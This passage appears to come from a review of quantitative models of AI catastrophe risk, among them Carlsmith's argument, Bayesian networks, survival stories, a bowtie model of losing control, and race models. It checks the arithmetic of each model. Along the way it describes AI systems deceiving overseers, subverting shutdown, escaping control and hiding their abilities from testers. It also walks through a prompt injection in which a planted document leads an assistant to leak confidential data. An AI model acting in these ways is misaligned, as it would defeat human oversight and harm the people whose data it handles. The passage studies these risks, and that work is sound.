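Both arrows into the deployment node have a basis in Carlsmith's text, which discusses at length how profit, power and deception could lead people to deploy an unsafe system. But he also lists other influences on that decision, including legal costs, the quality of testing and previous experience with alignment problems. The extractor chose which two influences to use as the node's parents. Meyer's prompt tells the language model to reveal the causal structure "already present in the author's thinking", but also calls the result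 one possible interpretation. It recommends extracting the same text several times, because arrows that appear every time probably reflect something the author stated clearly.

The network's probabilities follow Carlsmith less closely than its arrows do. He stated six probabilities for his main argument, while AMTAIR generated more than 100 questions about probabilities. Some are redundant, since there are separate questions for the probability of a statement and of its opposite. According to Meyer, the language model used Carlsmith's estimates where they were available and inferred reasonable values elsewhere. The printed prompt for this step contains the questions, the extracted outline and an instruction to estimate the probabilities, but not Carlsmith's report.

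This matters most when estimating what a policy would achieve. A chain needs probabilities only for the case in which every earlier premise is true, so Carlsmith never had to estimate how likely deployment would be if incentives were weak. A network needs that estimate too, because the effect of weakening incentives is the difference between the probability of deployment under strong incentives and under weak ones. The benefit of weaker incentives predicted in the table above therefore comes from numbers that the language model supplied, which may be sensible but are not Carlsmith's.

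Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. In the printed excerpt, humanity loses power with probability 0.208, and this leads to catastrophe 95% of the time. The probability of catastrophe should then be about 20%, but the excerpt gives 5%. The error seems to come from using 0.208, which is the probability that Carlsmith's first three premises are true (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40). The loss of power requires the first five, which have a joint probability of 0.054, and using that figure makes the probability of catastrophe about 5%. Even the three-node test has a similar problem, as the overall probabilities printed for "sprinkler" and "grass wet" appear to have been swapped. A program could catch such errors by recalculating the overall probabilities from the tables.

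Human summaries can also contain errors. An earlier chapter of the thesis, *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, attributes a different set of numbers to Carlsmith via the MTAIR project: 80%, 95%, 40%, 65%, 50% and 65%. These multiply to 6.4%, but the chapter gives the total as 5%. The premises also differ. One is that systems remain misaligned "despite safety efforts", a phrase that covers much of what governance and competition would influence.

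Meyer acknowledges in his abstract that extraction remains imperfect and validation preliminary. As one check, he extracted an argument by hand from a 2022 paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on how present-day AI could contribute to existential risk. In an appendix, *Bucknall Case Study*, he describes this as both a validation exercise and a way to learn where human judgement is essential. Comparing manual and automatic extractions is useful, but agreement would show only that a person and a language model had read a text in the same way. The text's author might still object to an arrow in the network, and agreement would not validate probabilities that the text does not contain.

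### A network built by hand

Pilditch, a specialist in modelling uncertain reasoning, built a smaller network without automatic extraction. *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* argues that multiplying a chain of probabilities, as Carlsmith did, assumes a single path from cause to effect. That claim is too strong, because the multiplication is valid for any pattern of causes as long as each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps.

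In Pilditch's own example, the error comes from one of the probabilities, not from multiplying them. Suppose that an advanced AI is feasible with probability 0.3, and that someone builds it 80% of the time if it is. The chance that someone builds it is 0.24. Pilditch then adds incentives, which exist with probability 0.6. If the AI is feasible, someone builds it 90% of the time with an incentive and 5% of the time without one. The answer drops to about 0.17, but only because the new figures imply that someone builds a feasible AI 56% of the time, not 80%. Adding the incentive node exposes the inconsistency between the original 80% and the more detailed judgement, which is a good reason to add such nodes.

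The full network concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning an AI capable enough for misaligned goals and loss of control to be serious concerns. Its structure resembles a murder case. The AGI needs a motive (misaligned goals), an opportunity (escaping human control) and the means (enough power), and somebody must also have built it. Five inputs have no parents:

| Input | Probability by 2070 |
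|---|---|
| Building an AGI is feasible and affordable | 65% |
| A workable design exists | 65% |
| Users cannot recognise the AGI's dangerous features | 50% |
| Users do not understand the system in which they put it | 40% |
| That system gives the AGI enough access to cause a catastrophe | 20% |

The last three are background conditions of a kind, but none is governance or competition. Another node represents whether people want to build and deploy an AGI, which depends on how dangerous it is and whether they can tell that it is dangerous. This node is a common cause of whether anyone builds the AGI and whether a dangerous one causes a catastrophe.

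Pilditch uses competition and governance to justify some of the probabilities. One is a 50% chance that someone builds a feasible AGI even if there is no incentive to, partly because rivals may be caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Pilditch puts the chance that a dangerous AGI causes a catastrophe even though people do not want to deploy it at 10% on average, with a range that allows for a severe crackdown.

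Pilditch ran the network 10,000 times each for 2070 and 2100, with values drawn from a distribution around each estimate. The probability of catastrophe was 1.68% by 2070, with a standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points, and 6.53% by 2100. If someone has built an AGI by 2070, the probability of catastrophe by then is 5.32%.

Pilditch left a sensitivity analysis to future work, but the tables show which inputs the result depends on. Putting the central values directly into the network gives 1.6%, close to the simulated figure. The result is proportional to the 20% chance that the surrounding system gives the AGI enough access, so doubling that input doubles the risk. It is also proportional to the probabilities of feasibility and a workable design, but these are already 65%, so they can rise less. Relative to its size, the 20% estimate is the most uncertain of the three, and Pilditch recommends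 more research on it.

The result also depends heavily on whether people can recognise the danger. If they know that an AGI has misaligned goals and could escape control, Pilditch puts the chance that they still want it at 1%. This estimate could be much too low if developers are competing, since one might go ahead for fear that a less careful rival would do so first. The next table compares the 1% assumption with an illustrative 60%, leaving everything else at Pilditch's central values.

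| | 1% want a known dangerous AGI | 60% want it |
|---|---|---|
| Danger never recognised | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Danger recognised half the time | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Danger always recognised | 0.2% | 2.2% |

If Pilditch's assumption is right, making the danger visible to everyone removes most of the risk, so a government should spend heavily on tools for inspecting AI systems. If competition pushes developers to go ahead despite the danger, those tools reduce the risk much less. Carlsmith thought it plausible that all reasonably cautious developers would eventually know that some AI systems tend to seek power, and that other people would use those systems anyway.

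## Governance as a safeguard that may fail: survival stories and a bowtie model

Carlsmith's premises are steps towards a catastrophe. Two later models instead list defences that could prevent one, and both include governance. Each defence has an estimated probability of failing. Competition between developers has no probability of its own in either model and appears only as a reason to expect a defence to fail.

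The first model comes from *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026). A philosophy journal published the paper in 2025, so some replies to it predate the 2026 version.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Each premise could be false in two ways, which gives four "survival stories".

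| Survival story | What happens | Part played by collective choice |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | The science is too hard, so AI never becomes extremely powerful | Small, though research needs funding and supportive norms |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful | The whole story depends on it |
| Alignment | AI systems have goals that give them no reason to destroy humanity | Some, since hostile treatment could give AI systems a reason for conflict |
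| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Some, through regulation and human supervision |

Destruction here includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. Survival has to last a few thousand years, a much harder test than surviving until 2070, the date Carlsmith uses.

The four stories form a "Swiss cheese" model, a common picture of accident prevention in which each slice is a layer of safety and the holes are ways it can fail. AI destroys humanity only if all four layers fail. In a fault tree, this would be an AND gate with the four failures as inputs.

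### The race as an argument against a ban

Cappelen and colleagues consider bans on AI more powerful than today's, on all machine learning, or even on artificial computation. Governments could enforce a ban by treaty, as they do with chemical weapons, or by monitoring the scarce chips that large models need. A strong taboo, like the one against human cloning, might also work.

Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that AI development will be banned. First, there is no global agreement that AI threatens humanity's survival. Second, governments and companies badly want what AI can do. Third, even if they all agreed that it was too dangerous, they would still be in a race. A developer that succeeds keeps the rewards but shares the risk with everyone else, and a developer that stops does not remove the risk, because its rivals carry on. In a reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues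 apply the race argument to whole regions. If unrest over lost jobs led Europe to ban AI development, the United States and China could continue, and the prospect of faster growth would tempt other countries to do so too. They also agree with one critic, Kate Vredenburgh, that a slowly growing risk makes a ban politically difficult, because no single year of AI development looks alarming enough to justify one.

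An accident might overcome these obstacles by convincing governments of the danger and giving them something obvious to prohibit. Like Carlsmith, Cappelen and colleagues cite nuclear power, and they add the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships. But cars and air pollution kill millions of people a year and have not been banned. Cappelen and colleagues concede that none of their successful examples has held back a technology for anywhere near a thousand years.

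Developers' incentives also make alignment and oversight less likely to succeed. Companies will want AI workers that advance their interests against those of other companies. If an AI were indifferent to humans and left the Earth, developers would go back to work on one they could exploit. Once a system is safely under control, developers will be tempted to give up a little of that control for a lot more power. A monopolist might do some of this too, but a close race would presumably make all of it worse.

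Yet Cappelen and colleagues describe the challenges to the four stories as "structurally independent". They acknowledge some overlap between the challenges to alignment and those to oversight, but their examples are the need for near-perfect safety and conflict between AI and humans, not competition between developers.

### From four layers to a probability

To estimate the risk, Cappelen and colleagues multiply four failure probabilities. If T is the technical plateau, B the ban, A alignment and O oversight, then:

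P(destruction) = P(T fails) × P(B fails given T fails) × P(A fails given T and B fail) × P(O fails given T, B and A fail)

One of their examples is a "cultural plateau fan", who gives the technical plateau a 5% chance of success, a ban 30%, alignment 20% and oversight 10%. The probability of destruction is then 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.90, or about 48%. Someone who gives every layer a 50% chance gets 6.25%. The results range from 0.01% if each layer works 90% of the time to 66% if each works 10% of the time. (According to the paper, the first of these people thinks survival 6,561 times more likely than the second does. That ratio is for destruction. Their chances of survival, 99.99% and 34%, differ by a factor of about three.)

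These inputs are examples rather than forecasts, and Cappelen and colleagues conclude from them only that the risk is probably at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must give alignment and oversight a combined chance of at least 75% to bring the risk down to 5%, since 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05.

The probabilities are conditional, so the formula does not assume that the layers are independent. As with Carlsmith's chain, the answer is right if the user properly accounts for the failure of the earlier layers when estimating each probability. The next table tests this with invented effects of competition. It assumes that intense and mild competition are equally likely, and that competition affects every layer except the technical plateau.

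| Probability of failure | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intense competition | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 17.15% |
| Mild competition | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.35% |
| Overall, updating after each failure | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 9.25% |
| Overall, without updating | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.25% |

If a ban fails, that is evidence of intense competition, so it should also lower one's confidence in alignment and oversight. A user who has just read that the challenges are structurally independent could easily miss this and enter 0.5 four times.

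Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, reaches a similar result from a different connection between layers. The best way to supervise a powerful AI may be to use another AI, which only works if people know how to align one. If half of the chance of successful oversight depends on this method, a failure of alignment cuts that chance from 50% to 25%, and the risk rises from 6.25% to 9.375%. (Grossi calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%.) The original 50% was already supposed to be conditional on alignment having failed, so the example doesn't reveal an error in the formula. It shows how easy it is to pick that number without thinking through what the earlier failure means.

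### Layers that get in each other's way

An attempt to strengthen one layer can also weaken another, as when an attempted ban makes oversight worse. Grossi imagines that funding for AI research dries up after an accident, but a powerful AI emerges anyway, mostly by improving itself. By then nobody has kept up well enough to control it.

Cappelen and colleagues describe the opposite problem in their "Crucial Scenario". In 2030, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because there is no disaster, nobody halts AI development, and in 2040 a stronger system destroys humanity. They suggest that people who hope for a ban may therefore have reason to favour making companies pay for accidents over licensing AI products in advance, because licensing prevents more accidents. On this view, one form of governance, licensing, can make another, a ban, less likely. If licensing cut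 the chance that oversight fails from 0.5 to 0.4 but raised the chance that no ban happens from 0.5 to 0.65, the product of the two would rise slightly, from 0.25 to 0.26.

The layer probabilities alone therefore do not show the value of a ban. With the cultural plateau fan's numbers, ruling out a ban raises the risk from 48% to 68%, but only if the prospects for alignment and oversight stay the same. Cappelen and colleagues note that the probability of destruction given a particular safety strategy may be more useful for decisions than the overall probability, which includes a guess about what humanity will choose. They do not calculate that conditional probability for any strategy.

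Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, argues that the four stories may overlook other ways to survive, so the product of the four probabilities is only an upper bound on the risk. Dung's main example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, in which aligned systems might restrain misaligned ones. Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle and are willing to add a fifth story, but they doubt that the overestimate is large. If rivalry between developers produces the many systems, competition could help humanity survive as well as endanger it. The product is also an upper bound only if the four probabilities are right, so a user who forgets to update them, as in the last row of the table, can still get an answer that is too low.

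### A bowtie around loss of control

The second model divides governance into several barriers. *Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* (June 2026) is a preprint that has not gone through peer review. It uses a bowtie diagram, which has an unwanted event in the middle, a fault tree of possible causes on the left and an event tree of consequences on the right. Preventive barriers on the left make the event less likely, and mitigative barriers on the right limit the damage. In this model, the event is humans losing control, by 2070, of an advanced AI that can pursue its own strategies.

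The preprint calculates the probability of this event as:

P(loss of control) = sum over threats of (base probability of the threat × product of its barriers' failure probabilities)

The table gives the preprint's central values. The last column multiplies them together.

| Threat | Base probability | Preventive barriers, with probability of failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | 0.15 | Containment 0.60, compute controls 0.40, alignment techniques 0.45 | 1.6% |
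| Power-seeking | 0.18 | Testing and audits 0.50, international frameworks 0.55, compute controls 0.40 | 2.0% |
| Deceptive AI | 0.20 | Training to accept correction 0.60, monitoring 0.50, alignment techniques 0.45 | 2.7% |
| Lock-in of bad values | 0.12 | Protocols for updating values 0.55, monitoring 0.50, alignment techniques 0.45 | 1.5% |
| Subverted shutdown | 0.14 | Hardware failsafe 0.65, kill switches 0.60, compute controls 0.40 | 2.2% |
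| Malicious misuse | 0.10 | Licensing and access control 0.45, international frameworks 0.55 | 2.5% |

The six results add up to about 12.4%. The preprint also gives each input a low, central and high value and draws from that range 1,000 times. The median is 12.8%, and 90% of the results lie between 11.3% and 14.4%.

Three of the preventive barriers are clearly forms of governance: international frameworks, licensing, and compute controls such as export restrictions. Testing and audits could be governance or a company's own practice. Misuse is the only threat with no preventive barriers other than governance.

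The right side of the diagram shows six consequences: collapse of infrastructure, economic and social breakdown, resource shortages, permanent lock-in of non-human values, human marginalization or extinction, and cascading global failures. Each has two or three mitigative barriers. The barriers against marginalization or extinction include international enforcement and emergency protocols for shutting down and isolating AI systems.

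### Where the numbers come from

The inputs come from published papers, reports and surveys, not from a new elicitation. For many barriers, the appendix describes the value as an inference with "no direct quote" behind it. The failure probability for international frameworks, for instance, is based on general remarks about enforcement and coordination in a report from the research organisation RAND and in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. One note on this barrier gives a range of 40–60%, but the simulation uses 45–65%.

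Some inputs also draw on experts' estimates of the total risk from AI, such as Ord's one in ten. Those estimates presumably already allow for the governance the experts expect, so using one to set the base probability of a threat and then multiplying by governance barriers counts governance twice. The abstract says the results "align with expert estimates", but this is less impressive when some of the inputs come from such estimates.

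Adding up the six threats is right only if no two happen together, which the preprint assumes. This is hard to believe of power-seeking and deception, since a power-seeking AI has an obvious reason to deceive people. The high values for the six base probabilities also add up to 1.28, which is impossible for mutually exclusive events. However, the effect on the total is small, since the central values would give 11.8% rather than 12.4% if the six paths were independent.

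### Which defence carries the weight

One advantage of layers is that most of these problems can be found with only a calculator. Every barrier has a name, a place and a number, so someone who thinks that licensing will fail 80% of the time can change one figure and see the effect. This is much harder with a network like MTAIR's. Layers also help people decide what to do. In Cappelen and colleagues' model, someone who believes in oversight should invest in detecting and disabling misaligned systems, while someone who believes in a ban should prepare to make political use of the next accident.

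With the preprint's central values, governance lowers the chance of losing control more than alignment techniques do. That chance is 12.4%, but it would rise to 19.5% if alignment techniques were certain to fail, and to 32.7% if the governance barriers (compute controls, international frameworks and licensing) were all certain to fail.

The preprint's own sensitivity analysis makes governance look less important than alignment techniques. Varying alignment techniques between their best and worst values changes the risk by about 10.5% in relative terms in either direction, compared with 5–6% for international frameworks and about 4% for licensing. But the analysis tests these two forms of governance separately and leaves out compute controls, which act on three of the six threats. Varying compute controls changes the risk by about 11.6%, slightly more than alignment techniques. When all three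 forms of governance move together from best to worst, the risk rises from 9.8% to 15.4%. A policymaker who relied on the published ranking could wrongly conclude that governance matters little.

Even the corrected ranking deserves little confidence. The preprint varies every barrier by the same 0.1 in either direction, so the ranking depends on the central values and on how many threats each barrier acts on, not on evidence about which barriers are more uncertain.

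### Competition across the barriers

Unlike the survival stories, the preprint explicitly assumes that its barriers are independent, but competition could easily weaken all three barriers against power-seeking at once. Developers in a hurry may cut testing short, their governments may refuse to join an international framework that would slow them down, and both may look for ways around limits on compute.

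The next table is an illustration, not a result from the preprint. Competition is equally likely to be intense or mild, and the base probability of power-seeking stays at 0.18. In the first version, intense competition sets each barrier to the worst value in the preprint's range, and mild competition sets it to the best, a change of 0.1 either way. In the second version, the change is 0.3.

| Loss of control through power-seeking | Change of 0.1 | Change of 0.3 |
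|---|---|---|
| Intense competition | 3.5% | 8.6% |
| Mild competition | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Average of the two | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Assuming independence | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Within the preprint's own ranges, the independence assumption makes little difference to the average. If competition matters more than those ranges allow, the assumption can understate the risk by more than half. Competition might also make power-seeking itself more likely, for example by rewarding companies for giving AI systems more freedom to act, which would raise the figures in both columns.

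The preprint's narrow interval is more misleading than its average. If competition moves every preventive barrier by 0.1, the total chance of losing control is 20.8% under intense competition and 6.6% under mild competition. Both are far outside the reported interval of 11.3% to 14.4%. Like Carlsmith's random draws, the simulation varies each input separately, so it seldom reaches such extremes. The preprint presents the narrow interval as a sign that its results are robust under its assumptions. It also warns that correlated failures could raise the risk, but a reader who sees only the interval would think the risk much better known than it is.

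Governance also appears on both sides of the bowtie. International frameworks fail beforehand with probability 0.55, and international enforcement fails afterwards with probability 0.50. If the two were independent, both would fail 27.5% of the time. But they would probably involve the same governments. If enforcement failed only when the frameworks had also failed, both would fail 50% of the time.

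The preprint seems to understate, by mistake, how severe the consequences of a loss of control would be. It reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10 if humans lose control. But multiplying the central value for each of the six consequences by its severity score and adding the results gives about 14 in that case, which is off the scale because several consequences can happen together. Multiplying 14 by the 12.8% chance of losing control gives 1.8, so the reported figure appears to be low mainly because humans usually keep control in the model, not because emergency shutdowns or international enforcement work well. On the same central values, a loss of control leads to human marginalization or extinction 23% of the time.

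## Risk assessments of 2025 that follow one pathway at a time

The bowtie model covers six threats at once. Three works from 2025 follow one pathway at a time, such as a ransomware attack on a small business, from the hazard (the source of danger) to the harm. The analyst usually holds laws, law enforcement and rivalry between developers fixed while estimating everything else. This makes the estimates easier to produce, but they apply only under those fixed conditions.

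### From hazard to harm

Murray and colleagues, of the organisation SaferAI, developed their method on cyber attacks. It has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with one kind of attacker, target and attack. Their lists allow 560 combinations, so they keep only the most relevant.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that experts can estimate.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
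4. Match each quantity to a measure of AI ability, usually a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if the attackers had an AI that could do tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

The result is a yearly figure:

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(an attempt succeeds) × damage per success

One scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business by a group in the middle of a five-level skill scale, has twelve probabilities. The group has a 50% chance of running its own code on the victim's machines, a 70% chance of gaining administrator privileges, and a 90% chance of collecting confidential files. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so the group completes these three steps about 32% of the time. To test their review process, Murray and colleagues changed the three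 figures to 85%, 90% and 25% and sent the scenario to an expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one expert and had warned him that some values might be false.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, sacrifice detail to cover many more dangers. Their assessor goes through a list of "aspects", which include an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, its means of acting (such as internet access) and the parts of society it could affect. For each aspect, the assessor asks what harm would become possible if that aspect reached its highest plausible level and the others stayed the same. The assessor then writes scenarios, gives each a severity from 1 to 6 and a likelihood from 0 to 8, and looks up the combined risk level in a table. The likelihood levels are broad bands, because exact probabilities would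 suggest more precision than anyone has. A simple scenario might break down as follows:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse given that it exists) × P(harm given misuse)

In one example, an AI assistant answers questions from a library of documents. A malicious outsider adds a document with hidden instructions, and the assistant stores it. During a later routine query, the assistant retrieves the document, follows the instructions and forwards sensitive data to someone who should not have it, so the harm is a breach of confidentiality.

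Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes six risks along seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm. For each risk, he draws a flowchart from a hazard to an event to a consequence and makes a comparison with a historical event. He gives no probabilities. In the biological pathway, the hazard is an AI tool for biological design, which a malicious actor uses to design, produce and release a biological agent. People could intervene early, by limiting what the tool can do, or late, by making a pandemic less likely or less severe.

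### Where governance enters

In the ransomware scenario, governance is part of the reasoning behind the probability estimates. The 70% estimate for gaining administrator privileges reflects that few small businesses use multi-factor authentication and some may not have installed security patches. The 90% estimate for collecting files takes into account a statistic that only 17% of small businesses encrypt their data. A law on minimum security standards could change these practices and therefore the estimates, but the scenario has no node for such a law.

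Murray and colleagues also take access to the AI as given. In one sample question, they ask how likely a criminal group "with full access to this LLM" would be to develop a certain kind of malware. (An LLM, or large language model, is the type of AI behind chatbots.) A licensing rule that kept the model away from criminals would not change the answer. An analyst could account for the rule by reducing the number of attackers with access, but would have to estimate that reduction separately.

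Wisakanto and colleagues leave more to the assessor, who has to record the system's safeguards, the context in which people will use it and the main assumptions behind each estimate. Governance can also modify a pathway through their "propagation operators", which describe how a risk spreads or grows from one step to the next. In one example, careless developers use AI to write insecure code, and self-replicating scripts exploit the weaknesses. Law enforcement cannot see what is happening, which eventually enables coordinated attacks that damage the economy. The operator is "information asymmetry", and the assessor decides whether it applies and how much difference it makes.

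An assessor can also vary society's own weaknesses, for example by asking what an existing AI could do if people became worse at working out together what is true. The background is therefore not always fixed in this framework, although the assessor normally changes only one part of it at a time.

Governance also appears at the end of the pathway, as something that can be harmed. "Governance breakdown" is one of six categories of societal harm to which an assessor can assign a scenario, and a disinformation scenario is an obvious fit. A government that has broken down would also be worse at stopping cyber attacks, but assigning the disinformation scenario to this category does not raise the likelihood of cyber attacks in the assessment. The assessor could write a new scenario to cover that effect.

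Chin treats governance mainly as a list of possible measures, as ASI-PATH does. Measures against intentional harm include checking customers' identities and regulating AI as a technology with both civilian and military uses. He does not estimate how likely governments are to adopt the measures or how well they would work.

### Competition as a pathway of its own

Chin does include competition between countries in the causal chain of his geopolitical pathway, where a race to develop AI raises tensions that lead to war. He calls the hazard a "destabilized geopolitical environment" and says any event could trigger the conflict. His remedies therefore concern relations between countries more than AI development.

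This shows competition in only one of the six pathways. A race could also lead a company to release the biological design tool without proper checks. Chin's biological pathway starts with developers building and releasing the tool, and he does not discuss why they released it when they did. He acknowledges that he analyses the risks independently and that real ones are more connected. In his example, an AI race leads an authoritarian regime to carry out an AI-enabled cyber attack on an autonomous weapons system.

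Murray and colleagues have less need to model competition, because they ask how much an AI of a given ability would help an attacker. The answer can be the same whether the AI came from a race or a monopoly. This is a sensible way to set aside a difficult question, but it also leaves out much of what competition might change, including how soon such an AI arrives, how well its developer protects it from theft and how many people can use it.

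An assessor using the framework of Wisakanto and colleagues could include rivalry between developers in a scenario or its assumptions, but rivalry could also distort the assessment itself. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that assessors need independent incentives and that bad incentives could systematically degrade the results. A company racing to release a product has a reason to underestimate its risks, which could lower the scores of many scenarios at once.

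### What a fixed background buys

The likelihood of an AI catastrophe under poor governance is very hard to estimate. Incident reports and the experience of security professionals make it much easier to estimate how often a particular kind of criminal gains administrator privileges at a particular kind of business. An expert can also recognise a wrong estimate of this kind, as the test with the altered figures showed.

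Even these narrow questions take a lot of work. Murray and colleagues want estimates of most quantities at about five levels of AI ability, and say that one scenario can take each expert up to a month of part-time work. Twelve probabilities at five levels make 60 estimates. Repeating them for strong and weak law enforcement would make 120, and three background conditions with two values each would make 480. Murray and colleagues have started using language models as substitute experts, partly because human experts are scarce.

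Stating the background conditions also helps experts answer the same question. Murray and colleagues warn that if experts imagine different mechanisms for each small step, the combined result may not describe any coherent scenario. The same could happen if one expert assumed the police were effective and another assumed they were not.

The other benefit is that AI systems can be compared. Suppose an assessor estimates that one system has a 4% chance of causing some harm this year and another has a 2% chance. If both figures assume the same laws, the difference presumably comes from the systems. The assessor may have misjudged the laws, but if better enforcement would halve both risks, the first system would still be twice as likely to cause the harm.

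This fails if background conditions affect the systems differently. Suppose people can use one system only through its developer's servers, while anyone can download the other. Without identity checks, the risk might be 4% for the hosted system and 3% for the downloadable one. Identity checks might cut the hosted system's risk to 1% but leave the other's at 3%, making the downloadable system the riskier of the two.

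### When the background changes

Murray and colleagues look about twelve months ahead. It is often reasonable to assume that laws and institutions will stay roughly the same over that period, but if they change, the estimates can quickly become outdated. Suppose a new law required multi-factor authentication and better monitoring, which cut the chance of gaining administrator privileges from 70% to 35% and the chance of running code from 50% to 40%. The group would then get through the three steps about 13% of the time, down from 32%. The same law would probably affect many other scenarios, and experts would have to revise each one.

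Wisakanto and colleagues recommend that organisations decide in advance what should trigger a new assessment. Their examples include major updates to the AI, newly discovered ways of exploiting it and scheduled reviews. New laws and new competitors would be good additions, since they could change the risk even if the AI stays the same. Wisakanto and colleagues also insist that assessors write down their assumptions, which should help show when such changes matter. If assessors record that an estimate assumes voluntary safety testing, readers can tell that it needs revision once testing becomes compulsory.

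A changing background also makes predictions hard to check. One of Murray and colleagues' models predicts that ransomware groups will carry out substantially more attacks of a certain kind once AI systems reach top scores on a benchmark called BountyBench. They expect security firms to notice the increase. If the increase does not happen, the model may be wrong, or law enforcement may have improved. Murray and colleagues recognise a similar difficulty. Attack rates and AI abilities are both changing quickly, so it is hard to attribute a trend to any one level of ability.

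### Adding up pathways that share a cause

A government deciding whether to allow an AI system needs to know the combined risk from all the pathways. Whether it can add up the separate estimates depends on what it wants to know. Suppose ten attack scenarios each have a 10% chance of causing $1 billion of damage in a given year. In the middle column of the table, the scenarios are independent. In the last column, law enforcement is weak in one year out of five. Each attack then has a 30% chance of success in a weak year and a 5% chance in any other year, so the average is still 10%.

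| | Independent | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damage | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| At least one attack succeeds | 65% | 52% |
| Damage of $3 billion or more | 7% | 13% |
| Damage of $5 billion or more | 0.2% | 3% |

Expected damages can be added even if the scenarios share a cause, but the chance of a very bad year cannot be calculated this way. Assuming independence here makes damage of $5 billion or more look about 18 times less likely than it is. This matters for Murray and colleagues, who want to support claims such as "there is an X% chance of more than $Y in damage this year". They do not claim to estimate total risk, because making each scenario detailed enough to estimate meant they could not cover everything.

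Wisakanto and colleagues report the highest risk level of any scenario instead of adding risks across scenarios. This prevents an average from hiding a serious danger. However, a system with one dangerous pathway gets the same headline figure as a system with forty, though a separate table shows how many scenarios fall at each level. In the example above, the most likely scenario has a probability of 10%, but the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 52%, even with the shared cause.

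### Proposed remedies

Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their list of research needs. They write that, "most crucially", the field needs methods for identifying and modelling correlated failures across multiple AI systems, because current approaches often look at one system at a time. They focus mainly on systems that interact, but systems that never interact could also fail together if the same race had led all their developers to cut corners.

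They consider Bayesian networks particularly promising for pathways that overlap, but add that people still need standard methods for building them and choosing the probabilities. They also suggest hypergraphs, diagrams in which one link can join more than two things, for risks that depend on several conditions at once.

Murray and colleagues, writing later in 2025, do use a Bayesian network to combine their estimates. They explain that when several steps share a cause, such as the attacker's skill, an analyst can add it as a common parent node. If the cause is unknown, the analyst can use a statistical tool called a copula to correlate the steps without changing any step's individual probability. For simplicity, they left the more advanced methods out of their cyber example.

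They also left out the connection between the number of attackers and the chance of success, although they expect easier attacks to attract more people. Weak law enforcement could increase both. Suppose law enforcement is equally likely to be weak or strong. If it is weak, 150 groups each attack once with a 30% chance of success, and if it is strong, 50 groups each attack once with a 10% chance. The expected number of successes is 25, but multiplying the average number of groups by the average success rate gives only 20.

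Their simulation preserves some correlation because each run draws all the quantities from one expert's estimates. If an expert expects weak law enforcement and therefore gives high figures throughout, those figures stay together. Carlsmith's random draws and the bowtie simulation have no such link. However, if every expert is unsure about law enforcement, the range of outcomes will still look too narrow.

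Among common causes, Murray and colleagues worry most about inaccurate testing. Their estimates of what AI adds depend on test results, so every scenario will look safer than it is if testers make too little effort or an AI deliberately hides its abilities. They think the probability of such errors would matter more than any other number in the network. Competition between developers could well increase that probability.

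## Race models: competition as the cause of low safety effort

In the models described so far, someone has to estimate how careful developers will be. Even MTAIR's race module is an input, and ASI-PATH's diagram does not include a developer rushing its own safety work. In race models, the modeller instead assumes that developers want to finish first, then calculates how much safety effort each would choose given its rivals' choices. The drawback is that a single probability represents everything between a careless developer and a disaster.

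### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds, so the risk depends only on the winner's safety level.

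A team gets a payoff of 1 if its AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e is the teams' enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A second important parameter, μ, measures how much capability counts compared with skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which is a large advantage if capabilities range from 0 to 1 but a small one if they range from 0 to 20.

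Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The expected loss is ε/n, because the team wins one time in n and its AI is then slightly more dangerous. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en). If that figure exceeds 1, the teams choose total safety.

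**Each team knows only its own capability, x.** The equilibrium is s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. Weak teams take more risks because they seldom win and so seldom suffer the consequences of their carelessness.

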